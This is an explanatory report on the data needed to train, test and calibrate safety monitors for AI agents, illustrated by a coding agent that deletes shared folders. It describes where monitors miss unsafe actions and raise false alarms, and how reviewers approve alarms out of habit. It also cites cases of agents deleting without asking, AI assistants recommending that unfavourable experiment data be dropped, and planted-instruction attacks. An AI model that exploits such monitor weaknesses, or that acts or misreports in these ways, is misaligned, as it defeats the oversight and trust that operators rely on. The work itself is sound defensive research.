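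A company with only a few hundred cases should probably start with a simple probe. Wu and Wei compared a simple probe, which reads one layer of the model at the last token (a token is a word or part of a word), with a more complex one, which reads every layer at every token and is the one the formula above describes. On the truth task, the simple probe did better at every size of Qwen2.5 when labels were scarce, and the complex one did better only with 10,000 labels or more.

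These results all come from short texts, cut off at 512 tokens, and half the examples are failure cases. Trajectories in the ATBench test set average nearly 4,000 tokens, and Wu and Wei did not test whether a probe can find one bad step in a long run. The main results also come from base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into assistants. On the truth task, Wu and Wei found lower errors for the assistant versions of Qwen2.5, so assistant models may need somewhat fewer labels than these results suggest.

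### Guard models can need fewer examples

A guard model starts with an advantage over a probe because it can already read a policy and roughly recognize harm. Training mainly has to set the boundary between harmful and acceptable content.

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, measured how many examples this takes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, to judge whether prompts and responses were harmful. In most versions, the model learned to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, had written the example reasoning after seeing the correct labels. The scores below are F1, where 1 is perfect:

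| Training | Safety tests | Tests with custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Full set, verdicts only | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| 500 examples with reasoning | 0.828 | 0.864 |
| 5,000 examples with reasoning | 0.842 | 0.871 |
| Full set with reasoning | 0.841 | 0.878 |

On the safety tests, 5,000 examples did as well as the full set, and 500 examples produced about four fifths of the improvement. Long explanations weren't necessary either, since a model trained on one-sentence reasoning also scored 0.841.

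The main results do not include a model trained on 5,000 verdicts without reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in examples comes from the reasoning and how much from Llama having already learned most of what it needed. A model's pretraining data contains a lot about hate speech and weapons but nothing about the coding company's folders or who is allowed to delete them, so the company's classifier may need more examples than these results suggest.

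*AgentDoG 1.5* reports a similar result for whole agent runs. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory generated a large pool of synthetic runs and trained its guard models on only about 1,000 of them. To choose them, it wrote a small set of prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect judgement. It then calculated which change to the model's parameters would most favour the correct judgements, and kept the training examples that pushed the parameters in that direction. The resulting 4-billion-parameter model scored 72.4% on the 1,000-run version of ATBench, close to the 73.7% scored by GPT-5.4, OpenAI's much larger general model. But GPT-5.4 had written the reasoning for the training examples, and the laboratory had to generate the large pool before selecting from it, so a company that collects 1,000 arbitrary cases should not expect the same result.

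### Training from a written policy

*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) starts without labelled examples. It needs a written policy and 10 to 30 unlabelled examples of the kind of text the control will see. From these, GPT-5-mini generates 1,000 labelled training cases for each policy.

The generating model first lists the ways cases can differ. For example, one policy applies when a user repeats the same message three times, and one variation is a message with a single word changed so that its meaning is reversed. For each new case, the program picks a variation and a label at random, and the model writes a case close to the boundary between the two labels.

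The method then checks the label with a debate between copies of the model. One copy, the advocate, always defends the intended label. Two others act as judges and have up to two rounds to agree. If both accept the label, the program adds the case to the training set. If not, the generating model rewrites the case using the judges' objections. The program discards the case after too many failed attempts.

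Mazza and Levi, who work for the company Plurai, used these cases to train several small models, including GPT-4.1-nano. They tested them on cases that people had selected or written, and on separate synthetic cases whose labels a person had checked:

| Policy | Nano before training, human cases | Nano after training, human cases | Nano after training, synthetic cases | GPT-5-mini, human cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
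| Repeated messages | 52% | 96% | 93% | 94% |
| Employee privacy | 70% | 87% | 98% | 87% |
| Plans that follow instructions | 52% | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Health advice | 80% | 89% | 99% | 73% |

On the first three policies, training brought the small model level with GPT-5-mini, the model that had generated its training data. Each human test had only 112 to 200 cases, so a difference of one or two points means very little. On policies like these, the company would gain a cheaper and faster control, which matters if the control has to check every command. On health advice, however, the trained model clearly beat GPT-5-mini.

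The label check was essential. When Mazza and Levi trained on cases that had skipped the debate, accuracy on human cases fell from 85% to 58%. When a single model criticised and revised its own cases instead, accuracy was 53%, about what a coin flip would achieve on a balanced test. Accuracy also rose as they added variations, quickly at first and then more slowly.

### How to make a synthetic failure

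A control for agents needs whole runs, which are harder to generate than short texts. *AgentDoG* describes how the Shanghai laboratory made more than 100,000 of them to train the first version of its guard model. Applied to the company's deletion problem, the process would look like this:

1. Choose a risk category. The program picks a source of risk, a type of failure and a type of harm. Here these could be a mistake by the agent itself, an action without confirmation, and damage to a system.
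2. Plan the run. A model writes a task and a sequence of steps, using tools drawn from a library of about 10,000, and marks the step where the risk appears. For example, a user asks the agent to tidy a project folder, and at the third step the agent finds a subfolder that two other teams use.
3. Generate the run and insert the failure. Other models write the user's request, the agent's actions and the tools' replies. At the marked step, the agent deletes the subfolder without asking.
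4. Build a safe twin. The same task leads to the same subfolder, but this time the agent asks the user first.
5. Filter the results. A program rejects runs with missing steps or invalid tool calls. A model then checks that the failure really happens and matches the chosen category.

The safe twin serves the same purpose as the matched pairs in Wu and Wei's datasets. Without it, a classifier could learn that any run with a shared folder is dangerous. *AgentDoG 1.5* builds both versions from one scenario, so they differ mainly in what the agent does at the critical moment.

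The laboratory filtered its generated runs because many were faulty, and it kept only about 52% of them. The rest had problems such as incomplete conversations, unusable tool calls, or labels that did not match what the agent did. At that rate, a team that wants 1,000 usable runs would need to generate about 2,000.

Each of these safe runs contains a risk that the agent notices and handles, but most real runs contain no such risk. A classifier trained only on twins could therefore learn to treat caution as the sign of a safe run and flag routine work. This problem is plausible but hasn't been measured. It should be easy to prevent by adding some of the company's many logs of ordinary work as benign cases.

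### What goes wrong with synthetic training data

Synthetic cases tend to resemble each other in ways their makers did not intend. In an extreme example, Mazza and Levi's material for their policy on plans included 112 plans that were supposed to break the instructions in various ways, but all had the same fault, a missing tag at the end. A classifier trained on them could have scored perfectly by looking for the tag. Mazza and Levi restored the tags and had a person introduce different faults to create new test cases.

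Even a deliberate effort to avoid such clues may only partly succeed. While Anthropic's Claude was writing the harmful-request pairs for Wu and Wei, a program counted words that kept appearing on one side and prompted Claude to use them on the other. Among more than 500,000 pairs, those with the word "never" only in the harmful request still outnumbered those with it only in the harmless one by 13,896. A round of edits reduced the difference to 7,377.

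Labels can be wrong as well. A check of the same dataset flagged 5.26% of the pairs, mostly because the supposedly harmful request was too mild or unclear. Wu and Wei left these pairs in. Label errors at that rate matter less than in Mazza and Levi's unchecked cases, but they make it harder to tell whether a probe's error of 0.05 comes from the probe or from the labels.

### Do the gains carry over to other data?

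Mazza and Levi's results suggest that some of the gain disappears outside the synthetic data. On three of the four policies, their trained GPT-4.1-nano did worse on human cases than on synthetic ones. For health advice, its error rate was 1% on synthetic cases and 11% on cases drawn from an existing collection of health texts. Some of the human cases were written for the test, so even these results don't measure performance in real use.

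For agent trajectories, the evidence is mixed. The next table shows the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter AgentDoG model and of the general model that the laboratory started from:

| Test set | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 68.4% | 91.8% |
| ASSE-Safety | 60.9% | 80.4% |
| ATBench, early version (500 runs) | 61.6% | 92.8% |
| ATBench, later version (1,000 runs) | 55.7% | 64.0% |

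R-Judge and ASSE-Safety come from other researchers, so the large gains on those tests are good evidence that the model learned more than patterns specific to its training data generator. The early ATBench result is weaker evidence because the laboratory made that test set with the same process as the training data, although with different tools.

The drop on the later version of ATBench is worrying. The model still caught 89% of the unsafe runs, but its precision of 59.2% implies that it also flagged about 61% of the safe ones, up from about 10% on the early version. The drop may be partly because the later version is harder, since GPT-5.2 also fell, from 90.0% to 69.0%. But Gemini-3-Flash, a general model from Google, scored about 76% on both. Whatever the cause, a control that flags most safe runs would be useless for blocking, and the early test results gave no sign of this problem.

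The coding company can look for the same problem before it pays for thousands of synthetic cases. It holds back a few dozen real deletions and a larger number of ordinary runs, along with some synthetic cases. It then trains on increasing amounts of synthetic data and plots one learning curve for the held-back real cases and another for the synthetic ones. If only the synthetic curve keeps improving, generating more cases won't help, and the company should revisit the variety of its scenarios and the accuracy of its labels. The real cases it uses for this decision become development data, so the final test needs different real cases.

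## How many test cases show that a control works?

The coding company kept 60 of its 200 deletion cases for the final test. If its action classifier catches all 60, its true miss rate may still be above zero, because a classifier that misses one deletion in 50 would also catch all 60 about 30% of the time. The company can, however, calculate an upper bound, the highest miss rate still compatible with the result.

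### A test with no misses

Call the true miss rate *p*. The classifier catches any one failure case with probability 1 − *p*. If the cases are independent, it catches all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If a control misses none of 60 test cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 4.9%. If the true miss rate were any higher, the control would catch all 60 cases less than one time in 20.

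The company can also start from the miss rate it is willing to accept and work out how many cases it needs:

| Highest acceptable miss rate | Failure cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/*n*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 300 cases the rule gives 1%, which is very accurate. For four cases it gives 75%, but the exact bound is 53%, so the rule is no use for very small tests.

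The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure. Fewer than one in 20 controls with a 5% miss rate would get through 59 cases without a miss. Passing the test does not mean that this particular classifier has a 95% chance of having a miss rate below 5%, because that chance also depends on how good the classifier was likely to be before the test.

Many tests are too small for even the loosest limit in the table. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners often assemble only 10 to 50 test cases. If a control has no failures in 10 cases, the upper bound on its failure rate is 26%, and with no failures in 50 cases it is 5.8%. All these figures assume that the cases are independent and resemble the failures the control will meet in use. Near-copies or unusually easy cases support a weaker claim.

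### When the control misses a case

The same reasoning works for any number of misses. For *k* misses in *n* cases, add up the chances of seeing 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *k* misses, and find the miss rate at which the total falls to 5%:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup> = 0.05, summing from *i* = 0 to *k*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* cases the control misses. The solution is the Clopper-Pearson upper bound, which is exact in the sense that its confidence level holds at any sample size. When *k* is zero, it reduces to the formula for a clean test. For the company's 60 cases, it gives:

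| Misses in 60 cases | Observed miss rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 12.4% |

One miss is enough to put a 5% limit out of reach. To recover from it, the company would have needed a larger test from the start. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, calculated how much larger for systems that control simulated robots. They wanted to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, and the next table adds the numbers for 95%:

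| Misses | Cases needed at 90% confidence | Cases needed at 95% confidence | Chance that a control with a 1% miss rate passes the 95% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 77 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 105 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 132 | 153 | 93% |

The last column shows the test's power, the chance that a good enough control will pass. A classifier that misses 1% of deletions, a fifth of the limit, would still fail the 59-case test almost half the time. With 153 cases and up to three misses allowed, it would pass 93% of the time, and a classifier with a 5% miss rate would still pass less than 5% of the time. A company that is limited to 59 cases should expect to reject some good controls.

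With a larger test, the observed failure rate can also be closer to the limit. At 90% confidence, GS and colleagues find that 306 cases are enough with 10 failures (3.3%), and 1,202 are enough with 50 (4.2%).

Some common methods give badly wrong answers when a small test finds no misses. The textbook interval adds and subtracts about two standard errors from the estimate, but with no misses the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval for the miss rate runs from 0% to 0%. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test results, has the same problem, because resampling 60 catches always gives 60 catches. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated many small AI evaluations and found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost every setting with fewer than 100 cases. For a single pass rate, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval,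 an approximation that works well in small samples.

Software can also mislead by printing a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between a lower and an upper limit. For 60 clean cases, the two-sided upper limit is 6.0%, so a test report should state which kind of interval it uses. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

### Benign cases don't count

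Only failure cases count towards *n* when the company bounds the miss rate. If the classifier also blocks none of 10,000 benign commands, the company can bound the false alarm rate at 0.03%, but the bound on the miss rate doesn't change.

A score that mixes two kinds of case also depends on how many of each the test contains. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs would measure 94% accuracy, and one with 900 dogs and 100 cats would measure 86%. To correct for this, Wiesbrock weights the results by how common cats and dogs really are. The company can't do that for harmful deletions because it doesn't know their base rate, so it has to report the two error rates separately.

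*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, calculates its intervals for the miss rate from attack cases alone. When it has fewer than ten misses, it gives no figure for how severe they were.

### What eight public test suites can establish

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) is the most thorough application of these formulas to AI safety tests. It audits test suites that measure how often a model produces a harmful output, and the same mathematics applies to how often a control misses.

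A model that produces harmful output on 1% of prompts has only a 0.5% chance of producing none on the 520 prompts of AdvBench. For a model with a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 59.4%, so a clean result is weak evidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Kaur finds that seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a model's rate is below 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%.

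The next table gives four of the eight. Its last column covers the harder task of distinguishing a model that produces harmful output on 1% of prompts from one that does so on 0.5%.

| Suite | Prompts | Upper bound after a clean result | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 0.1% | Power to tell 1% from 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.2% | 78% | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 67% | 18.7% |
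| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 59% | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% | 59.3% |

Kaur then turns the calculation into a list of sample sizes for different claims. Any clean test supports some upper bound. The stronger claims need these numbers of prompts, all without a harmful output:

| Claim | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
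| A model at this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The rows about odds compare a model that has the rate at the top of the column with one that has half that rate. In the first column, a prompt has a 0.99 probability of coming back clean under the higher rate and 0.995 under the lower one. Each clean prompt therefore multiplies the odds that the model has the higher rate by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995, and after 138 clean prompts the odds have halved. The odds fall slowly because a model with the lower rate produces only slightly more clean results.

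How far the odds need to shift depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If a regulator starts with even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, it needs the odds to shift by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean prompts at a rate of 1%, which is feasible, but 92,097 at a rate of 0.01%, which is far more than any of the eight suites contains.

Whether a single harmful output counts against a model depends on the two rates being compared. In 520 prompts, a model should produce about five harmful outputs at a rate of 1% and two or three at 0.5%, so seeing just one favours the lower rate. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful output favours the higher rate, and does so more strongly than a clean result would have favoured the lower one.

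These numbers depend on several assumptions. Kaur takes the harm rates from published estimates and applies the same ones to every suite, so the audit measures whether the suites are large enough and doesn't rank their quality. Kaur also treats prompts as roughly independent and the scoring rule as fixed, although a stricter judge would count more outputs as harmful and raise the rate. The suites also measure different things. XSTest uses safe prompts to test for needless refusals, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A clean result on any suite bounds the rate in real use only if the prompts resemble real use.

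Skilled testers can get more evidence from fewer trials. In an illustrative example from Kaur, a red-team campaign (an organised attempt to make a system fail) would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is safe increase ninefold. However, the campaign counts as one trial even if it included 100 attempts, because each attempt builds on the last. The testers also need to know the two success rates, so they have to run the campaign against systems they already know to be weak or strong.

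Most published results omit the numbers outsiders need to calculate a bound on the rate of harmful outputs. In nine safety disclosures from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outputs and the exact number of trials.

### Comparing two versions of a control

Showing that a new version is better than the old one takes much more data than bounding the miss rate of either. Kaur calculates that comparing miss rates of 1% and 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model for 80% power, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. A two-sided test requires 4,670.

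With 3,679 prompts, the worse model should produce about 37 harmful outputs and the better one about 18. The difference of about 18 is roughly two and a half times its standard deviation, just enough for the test to detect it in four runs out of five. With 299 prompts, the expected counts would be 3 and 1.5, and chance could easily reverse their order.

Larger miss rates take fewer cases to compare. If the company's old classifier misses 10% of deletions and the new one misses 5%, it needs about 340 failure cases for each version, assuming each is tested on a separate set. It can usually use fewer by running both versions on the same deletions and looking only at those where they disagree. Arawjo prefers such paired comparisons because a case that is hard for both versions no longer adds noise.

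With only 60 failure cases, the company can support the claim that its new classifier misses fewer than 5% of deletions, but probably not that the update improved the classifier.

### Testing 20 controls at once

Each test at 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of passing a control that misses too much. If the company tests 20 controls on separate cases and every one has a miss rate right at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) gives a figure of about 40% for ten tests.

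The usual remedy is to make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.25% for each of the 20 controls. A clean test then needs 117 cases per control, up from 59, to bring 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> below 0.0025, for a total of 2,340 cases. The Šidák correction is slightly less strict but also gives 117. As *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out, Šidák's correction requires independent tests, while Bonferroni's holds however the tests are related. GS and colleagues use Bonferroni's when they test one system under nine levels of noise.

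The company needs the correction if it puts each control into service as soon as that control passes, because every test is another chance to let a bad one through. If it launches the agent only when all 20 pass, the ordinary tests are enough, because a bad control would still have to pass its own test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, however, the company would almost never launch, even if every control were well within the limit. A control with a 1% miss rate has a 55% chance of getting through 59 test cases without a miss, so the chance that 20 such controls all pass is about 1 in 140,000. The company would need larger tests that allow a few misses.

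### Pass, fail and inconclusive

An ordinary software test either passes or fails. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents, adds a third verdict for tests with too little data. The tester sets a required success rate and calculates an interval around the observed rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

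In one example, an agent needs a success rate of 85% and achieves 90% whether it is tested on 50, 100 or 200 runs. The interval starts at 79% after 50 runs and at 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs it starts just above 85%, and the agent passes.

For the company's classifier, with 60 failure cases and a 5% limit on the miss rate, the verdicts would be:

| Misses in 60 cases | Verdict |
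|---|---|
| 0 | Pass |
| 1 to 6 | Inconclusive |
| 7 or more | Fail |

The middle range is wide. Six misses out of 60 is an observed rate of 10%, twice the 5% limit, but a classifier with a true rate of 5% would miss six or more about 8% of the time. If pass and fail were the only possible results, the company would have to treat one miss and six misses alike or pass a control without good evidence.

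Bhardwaj fails a set of tests if any test in it fails, and doesn't pass the set if any result is inconclusive. This is a sensible rule for risk controls, since a strong injection detector can't compensate for an untested deletion classifier.

### Why the company can't just keep testing until it passes

After an inconclusive result, adding cases seems like the obvious next step. In the earlier table, one miss in 59 cases isn't good enough but one miss in 93 is, so the company could run 34 more and hope for no further misses. If it found more misses, it could go on to 124 cases and then 153.

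Each added stage gives a bad control another chance to pass. A classifier with a true miss rate of 5% has a 4.8% chance of passing at 59 cases. If the company is prepared to continue to 93 cases, the classifier's chance of passing at either stage is 7.5%. With all four stages, it is 10.6%, more than twice the risk the company thinks it is accepting. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval keeps its guarantee only when the sample size is fixed in advance. Zhou and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a tester who checks the result after every case and is willing to continue indefinitely is certain to get a false positive eventually.

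There are methods that allow the tester to stop at any time. One of those that Zhou and colleagues describe is a running score based on a likelihood ratio. The company could apply it to the classifier like this:

1. Before the test, choose the limit (5%) and the miss rate it hopes the classifier has (1%).
2. Start the score at 1.
3. After each catch, multiply the score by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042.
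4. After each miss, multiply it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.
5. Pass the classifier if the score reaches 20.

For a classifier with a miss rate of 5%, each step multiplies the score by 1 on average, because 0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't tend to grow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test goes on. For a worse classifier the score tends to shrink, so the chance is even lower.

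| Misses so far | Cases needed, sample size fixed in advance | Cases needed, free to stop at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |
| 3 | 153 | 193 |

This freedom requires about a quarter more cases, which is worthwhile if failure cases arrive slowly and the company wants to check its progress. The company still needs to run the cases in random order. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which proposes ending an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough, warns that choosing cases based on earlier results, or a model that changes during the test, can invalidate the decision to stop. It also notes that Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework, doesn't shuffle cases by default. If a file lists the easy deletions first, a test that stops early will make the classifier look better than it is.

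Changing the analysis after seeing the results does the same kind of damage. Suppose the classifier misses one of the 60 deletions, and an engineer argues that the user had more or less asked for that deletion. Removing the case leaves 59 cases and no misses, so the bound drops from 7.7% to just under 5% and the verdict changes from inconclusive to pass. The engineer may be right, since people often disagree about how to label a failure, but nobody would have re-examined the case if the classifier had caught it.

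AI assistants make this easier. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an assistant that analysed product experiments and sometimes recommended dropping the days with unfavourable results. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven language models analysed experiments in which the true effect was zero. When they could try several analyses on the complete data, they reported an effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of the experiments, depending on the model, instead of the expected 5%.

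The company can prevent most of this by writing down, before anyone runs the classifier, what counts as a failure, how many cases it will test, how many misses it will allow and the grounds for excluding a case. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the same for research papers, along with reporting every configuration tested, including the unfavourable ones. If a case is still disputed, a reviewer who doesn't know whether the classifier caught it should decide whether it stays in.

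## How much data does it take to decide when a control should block?

The coding company set aside 40 of its 200 deletion cases to choose its action classifier's threshold, the score at which the control blocks a command. A lower threshold catches more harmful deletions but blocks more harmless commands.

These cases have to be new to the classifier, because it usually gives more extreme scores to cases it was trained on. If the training deletions all score above 0.9, a threshold of 0.9 appears to catch every deletion, but a new one might score 0.7 and not be blocked.

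### Nine catches among 5,000 alarms

Suppose the agent takes a million actions, ten of them dangerous. At the chosen threshold, the classifier has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 5,000 | 994,990 | 999,990 |

Only one alarm in about 557 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about nine in a million. Showing that would take about 333,000 harmless actions with no alarms, by the zero-miss bound. The company may well have that many actions in its logs, but about three of them would be dangerous, so someone would have to check each alarm before counting it as false.

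How the control should respond to an alarm depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Blocking immediately would stop one harmless action in 200. That may be acceptable for deletions, where the agent can archive the folder instead, but not for a command that a live service is waiting for.

Asking a person to review each alarm instead of blocking the action would take about 83 hours, at a minute per alarm, to find nine dangerous actions. People also approve requests out of habit. At the 13.6% refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment, the reviewers would stop only about one of the nine.

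Logging the alarms for later review interrupts nobody, but reviewers see them only after the damage has happened. A random tenth of the alarms would contain about one real case, so reviewers should start with the highest scores.

The company could also run a slower, more careful second check on flagged actions only, much as Claude Code's two-stage classifier does. If the second check cleared 90% of the false alarms and wrongly cleared 10% of the real ones, roughly 500 alarms would remain, about eight of them for dangerous actions. The second check would need its own threshold and its own labelled cases, taken from actions the first check had flagged.

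The chance of a false alarm also grows with the length of a run. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that a false alarm rate of 5% per step becomes 40% over ten steps if the steps are independent. Even at 0.5% per action, a harmless run of 100 actions has a 39% chance of raising at least one alarm. If an alarm stops the whole run, the company should calibrate on complete runs, scoring each run by its highest-scoring action.

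### A threshold with a guaranteed miss rate

The obvious way to set a threshold, putting it where the observed miss rate on the calibration cases equals the limit, often leaves the true miss rate above the limit. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this kind of rule on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with about 500 cases of the type they most wanted to classify correctly. They chose each threshold to keep the observed error rate on those cases at or below 5%, but the true error rate was above 5% in about half of the datasets. With 500 cases the excess is typically about one percentage point, but with 40 it could easily be three or more.

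Their remedy is an algorithm for Neyman-Pearson classification, which holds the more serious of two errors below a limit and then makes the other as small as possible. For the company, the serious error is a miss. The algorithm works like this:

1. Train the classifier without the calibration cases.
2. Score the *n* calibration failures and sort the scores.
3. Choose a limit *a* on the miss rate, and a small probability *d* of exceeding it.
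4. Set the threshold at the highest of the sorted scores that keeps the chance of exceeding the limit at or below *d*.

The safest choice is the lowest of the *n* scores. This threshold lets through more than a share *a* of future deletions only if none of the *n* cases came from the lowest-scoring share *a* of all deletions. Each case avoids that group with probability 1 − *a*, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *a*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Keeping this at or below *d* requires

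*n* ≥ ln(*d*) / ln(1 − *a*)

At 95% confidence (*d* = 0.05), the company needs at least 29 failure cases for a 10% limit, 59 for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit.

These are the same numbers as for a test with no misses, but here the control catches every case by construction. The guarantee holds because a random sample of 59 deletions will very likely include at least one of the hardest 5%.

The minimum applies only to the calibration cases. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that controlling the error this way does not require a minimum amount of training data. Even a badly trained classifier can have a guaranteed miss rate, but its threshold may have to be so low that it blocks most ordinary work.

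With 40 calibration cases, the company can't guarantee a 5% limit. It would have to move 19 more failure cases from training or testing. Its options with the 40 might look like this, where the false alarm rates are invented:

| Threshold | Highest miss rate, at 95% confidence | Benign commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the 40 scores | 7.2% | 6% |
| Second lowest | 11.3% | 1% |
| Third lowest | 14.9% | 0.5% |

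One unusual deletion with a very low score can push the safest threshold so low that the control blocks many harmless actions. But the company has to pick a row before it sees the scores, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it first checks which threshold is convenient.

Tong and colleagues show that when failures are rare, limiting missed cases can mean accepting many false alarms. They applied the method to 6,365 historical observations, of which only 60 preceded a state-led mass killing. Their results suggest that analysts who want 90% confidence of missing no more than 20% of future killings might have to accept a false alarm rate of up to 40%.

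### A guarantee that holds on average

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced a method that needs fewer cases. Applied to the miss rate, it picks the highest threshold for which

(misses + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *a*

The extra 1 stands for the next deletion. If that deletion is no different from the *n* calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1 scores. The chance that it is the lowest is therefore 1/(*n* + 1). Even if the calibration set has no misses, the company needs this chance to be at most *a*, so *n* must be at least 1/*a* − 1.

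| Limit on the miss rate | Cases for 95% confidence | Cases for a limit on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |

The guarantee is weaker because it averages over both the calibration data and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If many companies each drew 19 deletions and set the threshold at the lowest score, their average miss rate would be at most 5%, but about 38% of them could have a true miss rate above 5%, and 14% could have one above 10%. A company that sets one threshold can't tell whether it is one of them. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore describes control at high probability as the stronger guarantee for deployment, though it requires a more conservative threshold and typically more calibration data.

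The same threshold can support both kinds of claim. With 40 cases, conformal risk control lets the company set the threshold at the second-lowest score for a 5% limit on the average, because 2/41 is 4.9%. At 95% confidence, the limit for that threshold is 11.3%. The average is a reasonable target for a company that recalibrates often or runs many similar controls, since unlucky and lucky samples tend to balance out. For a single control on a live database, the company should use the 95% confidence limit.

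What the limit applies to also matters. *CORA* (2026) uses conformal risk control to decide which actions a phone agent may carry out, and limits harmful actions that go ahead to a set share of all actions. If ten actions in a million were dangerous, a control that blocked nothing would meet a 1% limit. Missing no more than 10% of the dangerous actions would require a limit of one in a million, and therefore at least 999,999 calibration actions. When failures are this rare, the company should calibrate on failure cases alone.

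### What both methods assume about future cases

Neither method assumes anything about how the scores are distributed, so they can cluster near 0 and 1 or spread out evenly. Both assume that future failures will resemble the calibration cases. Neyman-Pearson classification needs independent cases from the same population as future ones. Conformal risk control needs exchangeable cases, meaning that the order of the cases, including the next one, carries no information. A new underlying model or a new style of attack can break either assumption. If the company calibrates on synthetic deletions, the guarantee covers only deletions like those.

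Gao tested monitors that predict whether an agent will carry out a planted instruction. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm. Thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate at 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases.

One probe in the same experiment ranked cases well, with an AUROC of 0.922. But at the threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had decided in advance to require at least 40 such cases, and so treats the result as insufficiently supported. Still, a probe that could catch more than about 8% of similar cases would be unlikely to miss all 38.

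On a second agent benchmark, Gao had only 23 independent benign cases for calibration. Even a 10% limit on false alarms requires 29, so Gao rightly set no threshold. Results were more positive on datasets of high-stakes requests and model refusals, where monitors that combined activations with visible text caught 64% and 72% of cases, respectively, at the 5% setting.

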